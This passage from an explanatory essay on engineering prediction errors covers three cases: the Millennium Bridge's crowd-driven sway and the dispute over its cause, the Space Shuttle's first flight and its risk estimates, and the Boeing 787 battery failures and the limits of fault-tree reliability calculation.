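The frequency f is the number of times a second the span naturally swings from side to side and back. M is the modal mass, the effective mass that moves in that pattern of sway. The damping ratio c is the damping as a fraction of critical damping, the amount at which a deck pushed aside would return to rest without swinging past. The factor μ allows for people near the middle of a span feeling more movement than people near its ends. It equals 0.5 if the sway follows a sine curve along the span and the crowd is evenly spread. Low and Burnton suggest a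 value of 300 newton-seconds per metre for k, which means that each walker pushes a deck moving at 0.1 metres a second with an average force of 30 newtons.

The top line of the formula is the damping of the empty span, and the bottom line is the damping an average walker cancels. For the north span, Strogatz and colleagues give a modal mass of 113,000 kilograms, a frequency of 1.03 swings a second and a damping ratio of 0.0075. These values give the empty span a damping of about 11,000 newton-seconds per metre. An average walker cancels 150, so about 73 walkers would cancel all of it.

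With half the critical number of people on the span, half the damping remains. A sway caused by a gust of wind still dies out, though more slowly, and nobody notices anything unusual. Above the critical number, the crowd puts in more energy than the damping removes, so even a tiny sway grows. Low and Burnton point out that no size of movement is safe, because doubling the sway quadruples both the energy supplied and the energy lost, so their ratio stays the same.

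A test on the north span in December 2000 showed this sudden change. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, by Newland, an independent adviser to the trust that funded the bridge, describes the result. The organisers told people to walk at the pace that matched the span's sway, and added more walkers in stages. The movement increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, out of the roughly 700 the span could hold. It then grew so violently that the organisers stopped the test.

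The formula's 73 is less than half of 166, though the error is on the safe side for a designer. Part of the gap arose because sway grows slowly just above the threshold and the organisers were adding people faster than it could develop, but allowing for this in Strogatz and colleagues' own model changed their estimate by only about a tenth. Low and Burnton noticed that the instability did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the critical number, as if people went on walking at random until something else moved the deck. Their value for k was also a provisional one for all frequencies, and a value of about 130 would reproduce the test.

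An engineer can calculate a bridge's mass and frequency from drawings. The damping is harder to predict because it depends on small energy losses in the steel, joints and deck finishes, and Low and Burnton warn that textbook values are unreliable. The constant k describes how people respond to a moving surface, so engineers could find it only by watching people walk on one.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

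Crowds had made bridges sway sideways before. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 cases, more than a dozen of them from before 2000. A German footbridge swayed under 300 to 400 people, according to a report from 1972. Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge of conventional design, swayed in 1975 while demonstrators crossed it. In 1977 a suspension bridge in Chester swayed while full of spectators at a rowing regatta.

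The most detailed earlier work was Japanese. Fujino and colleagues (1993) filmed the extremely congested Toda Park Bridge, a footbridge that carried up to 2,000 people and had a natural frequency of 0.9 swings a second. They found that at least 20 per cent of the people on it were walking in time with its sway. KAKEN's *1992 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1992), an entry in Japan's database of research grants, describes the project behind that study. The researchers put people on a shaking table, used the results to build a model of a walking person, and simulated how the bridge and its walkers affected each other. The simulation largely reproduced the sway they had observed.

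This is hard to reconcile with the Arup engineers' statement in Ingenia that nothing in the literature had quantified the force. However, a simulation that matches one bridge does not by itself give designers a rule they can apply to others, and two of the project's three listed papers were in Japanese. The Arup engineers also said that earlier cases had not been widely published and that practising bridge engineers did not know of them.

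An outside view would probably not have helped a designer who lacked this knowledge. The obvious reference class was long footbridges, most of which had good records because they had never carried a critical crowd. Ingenia likewise states that satisfactory performance under a smaller crowd is no guide to what happens at the critical number. The useful reference class was bridges with a low sideways frequency that had carried dense crowds, but a designer had to suspect the mechanism before choosing it.

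Arup, which had a reputation to protect, stressed that the sway had nothing to do with the bridge's innovative form. That is a fair claim about the mechanism, since ordinary bridges have swayed in the same way, and the bridge's sideways frequencies were similar to those of other footbridges. But the critical number of pedestrians also depends on the bridge's mass, and Belykh and colleagues think its relatively low mass made it more susceptible.

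The designers made a model error by leaving out how walkers would react to the bridge's movement. The laws of mechanics were adequate, and engineers could explain the sway within weeks once they included these reactions. Simon's distinction between inner and outer environment is hard to apply here, because the crowd was part of the bridge's surroundings, but its behaviour depended on how the bridge moved. A list of the loads on a motionless deck would have left out the force that walkers exerted in response to the sway.

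### The repair

Arup considered making the bridge stiff enough to sway too fast for walkers to drive it. The centre span's slowest sideways sway had a frequency of 0.49 cycles a second, and Arup put the upper limit at which walkers could drive the sway at about 1.3. Raising the frequency nearly threefold would have required about nine times the stiffness, and more than ten times with the weight of the added structure included. The engineers chose to add damping instead.

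The amount of damping needed depended on how large a crowd the designers planned for. They chose two people per square metre, which is more than on opening day and above the density of about 1.8 at which people can no longer walk freely. On a deck four metres wide, the centre span would then hold about 1,150 people. If the modal mass is half of the span's 288 tonnes, the formula gives a required damping ratio of about 20 per cent. The bridge's original damping ratio was typically 1 per cent or less.

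Contractors fitted 37 viscous dampers, most of them under the deck. These resist movement by forcing fluid through a narrow passage. The contractors also added more than 50 heavy masses on springs, tuned to absorb particular vibrations. Most of these masses limit vertical movement, which had caused no trouble but might become a problem once the sideways sway had gone.

A crowd of 2,000 people walked over the bridge three times on 30 January 2002, at different speeds. Newland reports that the accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits. The crowd's density was about 1.5 people per square metre, roughly the opening-day peak but less than Arup had designed for. Because the effect has a threshold, a bridge that stays steady at one density may still sway at a higher one. But the engineers had also measured the damping directly, by shaking the empty bridge with a machine.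 The bridge reopened that February, according to London Museum's *London's Millennium Bridge*, and in 2021 Belykh and colleagues still described added dampers as a successful cure.

Designers of later bridges can use the formula, but they have to forecast the crowd. For a cycle bridge in Amsterdam, Low and Burnton's client settled on a design crowd of only 0.5 people per square metre, because designing for more would have been disproportionately expensive. The bridge's safety therefore depends partly on nobody holding a large event on it.

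### The dispute over the cause

In the model of Strogatz and colleagues, each walker has a natural pace and shifts it in response to the deck:

dΘ/dt = Ω + CA sin(Ψ − Θ + α)

Θ is how far a person has got through one left-and-right cycle of walking, and Ω is their natural pace. A is the size of the sway, and Ψ is how far the bridge has got through its own cycle. C measures how sensitive people are to the movement, and α is a fixed lag. On a still deck, A is zero and everyone keeps their own pace. As the sway grows, the people whose pace is closest to the bridge's frequency start to walk in time with it, and their steps then push in time with the sway. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* therefore treats the sway and the synchronised walking as one process that starts at a critical crowd size.

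The researchers chose C to match the test with 166 people, so their model did not predict that number. With C fixed, the model gave a typical sway of about 20 millimetres, the same as in the test. This match is loose because the test stopped while the sway was still growing. The researchers called their equation for the walkers tentative and proposed laboratory experiments to check it.

Belykh and colleagues argue that the bridge starts to sway before the walkers synchronise their steps. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the deck to the left and the other pushing equally hard to the right. If the deck then shifts to the left, the leg of the person pushing left leans further over and pushes harder sideways, while the other person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less. Together they now push the deck in the direction it is moving, although neither has changed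 the timing of their steps.

The team simulated this with three models of walking, adding people one at a time to a span based on the north span. Walkers could not synchronise in the first model, could do so weakly in the second, and had a strong tendency to in the third. In all three, the sway began to grow rapidly when the total damping fell below zero, and the walkers that could synchronise did so afterwards. The simulations used a damping ratio of about 2 per cent for the span, well above the figure Strogatz and colleagues used. This difference affects how many people are needed to set off the sway, but probably not the order of events.

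The best field evidence comes from the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, where instruments recorded a crowd driving two sideways patterns of sway at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 swings a second. Neither matched the average walking pace. The evidence from London is weaker, both for and against walkers falling into step. The well-known film of opening day shows people's heads and upper bodies rocking together, but not whether their feet were in step. The test with 166 people cannot settle the question because the organisers had told them what pace to keep. Fujino's figure of 20 per cent or more of walkers in step, which Belykh and colleagues list as at most 20 per cent, came from a bridge that was already swaying strongly.

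The newer theory is also incomplete, because whether a simulated walker adds energy or removes it can depend on whether the person balances relative to the moving deck or to a fixed point outside it. Limited evidence from laboratory work with virtual reality gives some support to the fixed point, which is the version that adds energy. Synchronised walking may also have made the sway on opening day worse once it had begun. Still, the newer theory better fits the observations of how such sways start, and Allan McRobie co-wrote both the 2005 paper and the 2021 one. The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested a similar explanation four days after the opening, in a letter that compared the walkers to people standing up together in a small boat.

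Arup's formula still holds under the new theory, because it uses the measured force and does not depend on why people produce it. Its upper limit of 1.3 swings a second is less certain, since Arup based it on how fast people walk. Belykh and colleagues warn that anyone who believes in synchronisation might consider a bridge safe at 0.4 swings a second, because nobody would walk slowly enough to match it. Arup had already avoided that mistake, because its tests found no lower limit. At 0.48 swings a second, people kept up their steps and followed a snaking path, as they do on a ship.

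As with Castle Bravo, the first accepted explanation lasted for years. Feldman (2010), in *London bridge's wobble and sway*, asked whether the footbridge had been wrongly explained, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had. That suspension bridge, in Washington State, collapsed in a wind in 1940. Its designers had checked that it could withstand steady wind pressure, but not whether the wind could make it oscillate. Textbooks later blamed resonance, meaning that the wind had pushed regularly at the bridge's natural frequency. AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* describes how the engineers K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan argued against this in 1991. In their account, the wind amplified a twisting motion that the deck already had. The formula for this in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is almost the same as Arup's, with wind speed in place of the number of walkers. Above a certain speed,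 the wind more than cancels the bridge's damping, and the twisting grows with every swing. A calculation of steady pressure on a motionless deck could not have revealed this.

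## The Space Shuttle's first flight

Aircraft designers normally look for omissions of this kind in flight tests that start gently and approach severe conditions in small steps. NASA could not test the Space Shuttle this way, because once it left the launch pad it had to reach orbit, re-enter the atmosphere and land. The Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter, an external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. Its first orbital flight began on 12 April 1981 with two astronauts aboard, and NASA had flown no uncrewed orbital test before it. Young, Underwood and colleagues explain in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle* that managers decided against such a test when development began in 1972, so engineers had to predict the orbiter's behaviour accurately enough for the crew's lives to depend on their predictions.

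### How engineers predicted the flight

Most of the predictions came from wind tunnels. NASA and its contractors built 101 models and tested them for about 46,000 hours. Air flows around a small model as it does around the real craft only if certain ratios match, including the Mach number, which is the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound, and the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity. The tunnels could come close to flight conditions for much of the descent, but they could not match both ratios above Mach 15. The orbiter would meet the atmosphere at about Mach 27. For the fastest part of the descent, engineers relied on a different ratio, which describes the effects of the thick layer of slowed air around the vehicle.

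Engineers calculated some of the effects that rigid models could not show. For example, a computer program predicted that air pressure would twist the tail and reduce the rudder's power by 40 per cent. The effect was so large that the engineers did not want to rely on theory alone, so they also built and tested a flexible model tail.

The only flight tests were glides below the speed of sound in 1977, when a Boeing 747 released another orbiter in mid-air. *Space shuttle entry longitudinal aerodynamic comparisons of flights 1-4 with preflight predictions* (Romere and Whitnah, 1983) reports that NASA certified the orbiter for the faster part of the descent based on wind tunnel tests and analysis.

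The engineers also stated how wrong each prediction might be. They based the smallest error they could expect on the disagreements between tests of the same shape in different tunnels, with different models or by different teams. They based the largest on how far earlier aircraft of similar shape had departed from their predictions. That record stopped below Mach 3, so for higher speeds the engineers usually multiplied the disagreement between tunnels by 1.5. They then simulated the descent with these errors included and chose the settings that left the most control to spare.

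Researchers at NASA's Langley centre found one serious problem only in January 1980. At Mach 6, the orbiter's resistance to swinging sideways differed greatly from the prediction. Earlier tests had turned the model in steps of one or two degrees and so missed changes within half a degree. Simulations showed that the orbiter might go out of control if it rolled from one side to the other at that speed, so NASA changed the flight path to avoid the manoeuvre.

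### What the flight confirmed

Most of the descent went as predicted. The ratio of lift to drag stayed within the stated band until the orbiter had slowed almost to the speed of sound. Later flights confirmed the prediction for the rudder. After four flights, Young and colleagues judged that engineers had predicted the orbiter's stability and control better than those of most other aircraft. In the final glide, the ratio of lift to drag was 5 to 10 per cent higher than expected because engineers had overestimated the drag from the heat-resistant tiles. NASA's *STS-1 Symposium Presentation Material* (1981) lists this among several reasons why the orbiter landed about 940 metres further along the runway than planned.

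The ascent also ended very close to its target. The main engines shut down about 140 metres too high, with the vehicle travelling about 1 metre a second too slowly. But the boosters had separated 3.2 kilometres higher than predicted, and Wallace, Austin and colleagues report that the flight data did not verify the aerodynamic predictions for the ascent. The vehicle still reached its target because its guidance system kept measuring the flight path and correcting it, so the accurate arrival was weak evidence that the aerodynamic predictions were right.

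A solar flare two days before launch helped make the drag in orbit 1.9 times the predicted value, and the orbiter drifted about 30 kilometres from its planned position before controllers corrected the error. During its first banked turn on the way down, the orbiter swung up to four degrees sideways, far more than in the simulations, because engineers had misjudged how exhaust from the steering jets would disturb the surrounding air. Two years later they still had not found the right ratio for reproducing this disturbance in a wind tunnel.

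### The nose-up tendency

The largest aerodynamic error concerned trim. An aircraft is in trim when the forces raising its nose balance those lowering it, so it holds a steady angle. The orbiter re-entered with its nose raised about 40 degrees and its belly facing the airflow. Pressure under the front of the belly pushed the nose up, while pressure under the rear pushed the tail up, which lowered the nose. A body flap, a hinged panel at the tail beneath the main engines, adjusted the balance. Lowering the flap into the airflow lifted the tail and brought the nose down.

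Above Mach 10, the nose tended to rise more than predicted. To hold it steady, the flap had to move down about 16 degrees, twice the expected amount according to *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995). The air's overall push acted further forward than predicted by up to 0.7 per cent of the orbiter's length, or about 23 centimetres, which was well outside the stated band.

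The cause was the heat of re-entry. At re-entry speeds, a shock wave forms in front of the vehicle and heats the air until its molecules break apart, which absorbs energy. This lowers the air's ratio of specific heats, which affects how its pressure changes as it expands. The ratio is 1.4 in ordinary air, but Brauckmann and colleagues calculated that it fell to about 1.14 near the orbiter's belly. Towards the rear, the belly curves away from the airflow, so the air expands and its pressure drops. With the lower ratio, the pressure drops further and the air pushes less on the tail.

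Ordinary wind tunnels could not reproduce this. A tunnel reaches a high Mach number by expanding gas through a nozzle, which also cools it. Sound travels slowly in cold gas, so the flow can reach Mach 10 while moving much more slowly than a returning spacecraft. It then has too little energy to break up the air molecules when it hits the model. In the 1995 study, the air supplying the Mach 10 tunnel was only about 730 °C before it expanded. All the air tunnels had this limitation, so their results could agree closely and still be wrong, and multiplying the differences between them by 1.5 did not account for the shared error.

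Calculations in 1974 had suggested that hot air would push the nose up, but the computer programs of the time could not represent the orbiter's shape well enough for engineers to rely on the result. The team left the prediction unchanged and widened its uncertainty band on the nose-up side, which was the right direction, but they did not widen it enough. This was a model error, as on the Millennium Bridge, except that here the designers knew roughly what their model lacked.

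Brauckmann and colleagues later tested the explanation directly by putting models in a tunnel filled with tetrafluoromethane, a heavy gas whose ratio of specific heats is about 1.15 even without extreme heat. In flight, the pitching-moment coefficient, a standard measure of the tendency to turn the nose up, had exceeded the prediction by about 0.03. Changing from air to the heavy gas raised the coefficient by 0.027 with the flap down and 0.029 with the flap level. In helium, which has a higher ratio than air, the model's nose tended to turn down compared with the flight.

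Computer simulations that included the chemistry of hot air gave an increase of 0.028 with the flap down. In *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap*, Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene (1994) calculated flap angles within 10 per cent of those in flight. The simulations made the flap more powerful than originally predicted, whereas an analysis of the early flights had found the original prediction correct. Even so, the evidence for the cause is much stronger than the evidence for the missing lithium reaction at Castle Bravo, because adding hot-air chemistry to the model reproduces nearly the whole discrepancy.

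The orbiter stayed under control because its designers had kept some control power in reserve for errors in the aerodynamic predictions, and the flap could move further than 16 degrees. This reserve could help with any small enough error, even if the designers did not know its cause.

### The pressure wave at ignition

A more dangerous surprise had come at launch, when the boosters ignited and their exhaust sent a pressure wave back up at the vehicle. Engineers had expected a wave and had estimated its strength using a 6.4 per cent scale model, with small Tomahawk rocket motors as the boosters. *Development of space shuttle ignition overpressure environment and correlation with flight data* (Lai, 1983) reports that the real wave was much more severe than the estimate.

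The orbiter also responded to the wave more strongly than predicted. *STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Subsystem Failure Assessment* (Wu and Zipay, 2021) gives cockpit accelerations of between −2 and +3.5 times gravity. In the nose, six thin titanium struts held a propellant tank that weighed about 700 kilograms when full. One strut buckled and stayed bent. Wu and Zipay calculate that two others, one of them on a neighbouring tank, may also have buckled and sprung back. Loads on the rear heat shield reached or came close to the design limit.

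According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*, the wave also pushed the body flap well past the point where its hydraulics should have been damaged, and nobody knew this during the flight. Two days later, the orbiter needed the same flap to move twice as far as planned. An analysis that treated these two surprises separately would have missed the possibility that the first could disable the flap needed to handle the second.

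According to NASA's post-flight presentation, the launch noise was as expected from tests at the same 6.4 per cent scale. The method worked for the roar of the engines but not for a brief pulse at ignition, so accuracy for one quantity did not guarantee accuracy for another. Engineers redesigned the scale model, comparing it with measurements from the flight, and used it to find a remedy. For the second flight, NASA sprayed more water at the pad to weaken the wave and reinforced the struts.

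### Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle

The uncertainty band around each aerodynamic prediction did not give the probability of losing the vehicle. That probability became a public issue after January 1986, when the orbiter Challenger broke up during launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and managers gave the lowest.

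Feynman also cited a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. That count included new rockets with design faults that their builders later corrected. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 could probably not be achieved.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure had been right. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled the argument, because such a run was likely on either estimate.

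Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety office used 30 years of experience to re-estimate the risk of earlier flights. The Shuttle had become ten times safer than on its first flight, according to a Florida Today report reproduced by collectSPACE. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) reports that the risk changed in steps rather than falling steadily, and that it could rise when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. These figures come from a model built with hindsight, and nobody can check the one for the first flight by repeating that flight. But they suggest that even 1 in 100 was too optimistic for the early missions.

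John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". This is fair for the detailed reconstruction, which depended on faults discovered later, but too generous as a defence of the 1 in 100,000 estimate, because the range safety officer's count already pointed to a risk hundreds or thousands of times higher. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely find that new launch vehicles in general have failed in their early flights significantly more often than risk assessments predicted. Such assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and use have removed many of its early faults, so Cross and Vesely start from the historical record of launches.

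Engineers could predict the orbiter's average behaviour well because almost every wind-tunnel run measured the quantity they wanted, and a single descent then let them check their predictions over the whole range of speeds. A safe flight reveals much less about the chance of disaster, unless somebody examines how close it came to one. After the first flight, NASA listed foam from the external tank among the debris that might have damaged the orbiter's tiles, and its engineers recommended changes to reduce the hazard. In 2003, foam from the tank broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry.

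Damage to the shuttle's boosters was a similar warning before the Challenger accident. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman reported that officials had called this a safety factor of three. He objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so the damage showed that they did not understand the joint, and nobody could predict how deep the next erosion would be.

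## The Boeing 787 battery and the calculation of rare failures

The maker of a new airliner has to calculate how likely serious failures are before the aircraft may carry passengers, and a regulator reviews the calculation. Boeing calculated that a cell in the 787's lithium-ion batteries would vent, or release hot gas through a safety disc, about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed in this way within nine days, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

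### The two failures

The 787 has two large batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the system that included the batteries, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to make them.

On 7 January, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found flames at the auxiliary battery. On 16 January, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan after its main battery failed during the climb. Regulators then grounded the 787. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), and the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB), which investigated the Takamatsu incident, both concluded that one cell had overheated and that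 the failure had spread to other cells. They attributed the overheating to a short circuit inside the cell, with certainty in Boston and as the probable cause in Takamatsu. In this kind of overheating, which engineers call thermal runaway, the cell's own chemical reactions produce heat faster than the cell can lose it.

If Boeing's rate had been right, the expected number of failures in 52,000 hours would have been 0.0052. For failures that occur independently and at a constant rate, with m expected, the chance of two or more is

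P(2 or more) = 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m)

With m = 0.0052, this is about 1 in 74,000. The figure slightly overstates the evidence against Boeing's estimate, because nobody would have calculated it if the battery had worked. But even if the aircraft had 1,000 components with the same estimated rate, the chance of any of them failing twice so early would have been only about 1.3 per cent.

The JTSB put the observed rate at 4 failures per 100,000 flight hours, 400 times the estimate. Two failures are too few to determine the rate precisely, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,400 times the estimate. Both failures happened in winter, so the rate may not have been constant.

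### How a design becomes a failure rate

Boeing's safety assessment began with a list of hazards and a limit on how often each could happen. Venting with fire counted as catastrophic, so it had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Venting with smoke but no fire had to happen less than once in 10 million. Engineers then drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the component failures that could cause it. To calculate the probability of a hazard, engineers multiply the probabilities of the failures if they must all happen together. If any one failure is enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

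Boeing believed that only overcharging could cause a fire. Thales's tree for overcharging included failures of the charger, of the unit that monitors the battery, and of the contactor, a switch that disconnects it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any flight hour the charger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overcharging the battery, the monitoring unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing this, and the contactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to open. Then

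P(fire) = 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. The attraction of the method is that nobody has to test anything for a billion hours. A few thousand hours of testing can support a figure of 1 in 1,000 for each part, and multiplication does the rest.

The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that one charger failure in 100 comes from a voltage surge that also disables the monitoring unit and the contactor. The probability that a surge makes all three fail is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. Volcanic ash caused a shared failure of this kind in June 1982, when it stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over Indonesia. The sociologist John Downer argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that regulators' calculations about backup parts contain ambiguities of this kind and so predict the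 parts' benefits imperfectly.

A tree can also lack a branch. Boeing's analysis allowed a short circuit inside a cell to cause smoke, but not fire. AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013) reports that Boeing put the chance of a short circuit at once in 10 million flight hours. If every short circuit led to a fire, the total would be

P(fire) = 0.000000001 + 0.0000001 = 0.000000101

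or about 100 times the limit. So the design could have missed its fire target even if Boeing's failure rate had been correct.

### The source of the battery's failure rate

GS Yuasa had no service record for the new cell, so it used about 14,000 large industrial cells of similar construction. It knew of no failures among them. A record without failures does not imply a rate of zero, because a cell with a low failure rate will usually survive a short period. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that the record supports at confidence level C is therefore

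λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

GS Yuasa chose a confidence level of 60 per cent, which gives 0.92/T. JTSB objected that statisticians normally use 95 or 99 per cent. At 95 per cent the formula gives 3.0/T, which would have raised the estimate a little more than threefold, far too little to explain the observed rate.

The larger error was probably the choice of industrial cells as the reference class. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the stresses on cells in industrial use and in an aircraft, where, for example, altitude keeps changing. The active materials also differed. GS Yuasa maintained that the chemistry could change what happened when a cell failed, but not how often cells failed. According to AIN, Boeing's Mike Sinnett acknowledged that "we can't account for every single possible method of short-circuit".

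### The test behind the missing branch

Boeing based its belief that a short circuit would stay within one cell mainly on a single test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged prototype battery. That cell released smoke and its neighbours warmed up, but none of them vented. Boeing then proposed leaving the nail test out of the certification programme, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed.

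The prototype differed from the final battery, and its case lacked the ground wire that connects the case to the airframe in the aircraft. GS Yuasa also ran the test well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C. After the incidents, investigators repeated it under other conditions, NTSB working with the testing company UL:

| Who ran the test | Ground wire | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
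|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Mild | No |
| JTSB | No | 30 °C | No |
| JTSB | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |
| NTSB and UL | No | 70 °C | Yes |

Either the ground wire or a high temperature was enough to make the failure spread, and the 2006 test had neither. The pattern is not certain with so few trials, but the wire's effect has a plausible mechanism. In the grounded test at 30 °C, the punctured cell swelled until it touched a metal bar, and about 1,000 amperes flowed through the ground wire. Electric arcs inside the case then very likely helped the failure spread.

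The temperature limit was also unreliable. Boeing had used the same limit as for nickel-cadmium batteries in other aircraft, but the NTSB and UL found that the new cells began to heat themselves at about 62 °C.

This was a model error, even though the hazard was known. In 2006 the FAA wrote that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to thermal runaway than older types, and its special rules for the 787 required a design that prevented it. The NTSB found that Boeing never explicitly stated in its assessment the assumption that runaway would stay in one cell. No document linked the FAA's rule to a test that could check it, and several independent reviews missed the gap. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing used for the assessment advised adding extra caution wherever engineers could not fully justify a critical assumption.

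### A redesign for an unknown cause

Neither investigation found what caused the short circuits, partly because the heat had destroyed the evidence. The JTSB considered three possibilities: lithium metal that had built up during charging in the cold, stray metal particles, and damage to the sheet separating the electrodes. The NTSB found that the manufacturing process at GS Yuasa's factory could leave wrinkles and metal debris in the cells, but it could not show that either had started the fire.

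Boeing therefore could not simply remove the cause. It narrowed the voltage range and tightened factory tests to make a cell failure less likely, and added insulation between cells to stop a failure from spreading. It also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. Ray Conner, then head of Boeing's airliner division, called the enclosure the ultimate layer of protection, according to Flight Safety Foundation. Engineers do not need to know why a cell fails for the enclosure to work. Like the Shuttle's spare control power, it protects against a range of causes as long as their effects stay within its capacity.

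The 787 returned to service in April 2013. In January 2014, a cell vented in the main battery of a parked 787 at Narita airport near Tokyo. The JTSB reports that the other seven cells kept a normal voltage, and that the enclosure sent the escaping fluid overboard instead of into the cabin. So the redesign had limited the damage from this failure, but it had not eliminated cell failures. The incident did not test the enclosure against a failure of all eight cells.

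The 787's original battery clearly missed its target. In March 2014, a joint team from the FAA and Boeing concluded that the 787 had "met its intended safety level", which may be fair for the aircraft as a whole.

### How many hours it takes to support a low rate

The formula that GS Yuasa used also determines how much failure-free operation a very low rate requires. At 95 per cent confidence,

T = 3.0 / λ

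so supporting a rate of one in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. A single unit would have to run for some 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 820 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Even if no 787 battery had failed in the first 52,000 hours, that record would have supported only a rate of about one in 17,000 hours, far from one in 10 million.

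*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion about programs on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers find and fix its faults, but this still requires far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. The calculated benefit depends on assuming that the versions fail independently, the same doubtful assumption made in a fault tree.

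Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that even a long failure-free test gives only modest assurance about the future. If someone starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). The system therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving another period as long as the test. After a test of 10,000 hours, the chance of surviving a billion more would be about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

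*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, which cites Littlewood and Strigini's result, reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, although it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

An engineer can still believe in a failure rate of one in a billion after a short test, but nearly all of that confidence must come from other evidence, such as an analysis of the design or the record of similar systems. People disagree about how much each contributes.

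### Downer's argument from long service

The FAA requires every safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. Large fleets have since flown long enough to show that the FAA was usually right to approve their systems. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) and an earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), that assessments of the designs cannot explain this success.

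A test or model reproduces only the features of real use that its makers thought important. Small omissions often do not matter for a system that may fail once in 10,000 hours, but if it may fail only once in a billion, the engineers must also have considered conditions so rare that no test is likely to include them. Downer concludes that the predictions ought to be unreliable, and that they succeed because most of a new airliner's design comes from earlier ones. Regulators know how those earlier airliners performed, check that the changes will do no harm, and expect about the same reliability.

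Manufacturers made the 787's predecessors safe by investigating accidents and changing designs slowly enough for the lessons to remain relevant. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1954, investigators found that stress concentrated at the corners of the rectangular windows had caused cracks, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners now have rounded windows. Manufacturers also adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

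Downer cites Concorde as an example of what happens when designers depart from the familiar pattern. Concorde had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer calls ten times worse than the record of ordinary airliners. With only one crash, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about one in 9,000 flights to one in two million, so Concorde may have been as safe as ordinary airliners.

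Nuclear reactors lack a comparable record, because there are few of them and their designs vary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so that rate implied about 0.7 accidents. Three major accidents had occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the study's rate, the chance of three or more was about 3 per cent. Chernobyl's Soviet design differed greatly from the two American reactors in the study, and if it is excluded, the chance of at least two accidents is about 16 per cent. The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors overall, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the 787 battery. Downer notes that experts could dismiss each accident as irrelevant to other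 designs, and that even a perfect record up to 2011 would have been too short to demonstrate the reliability regulators require.

### Replies in defence of reliability analysis

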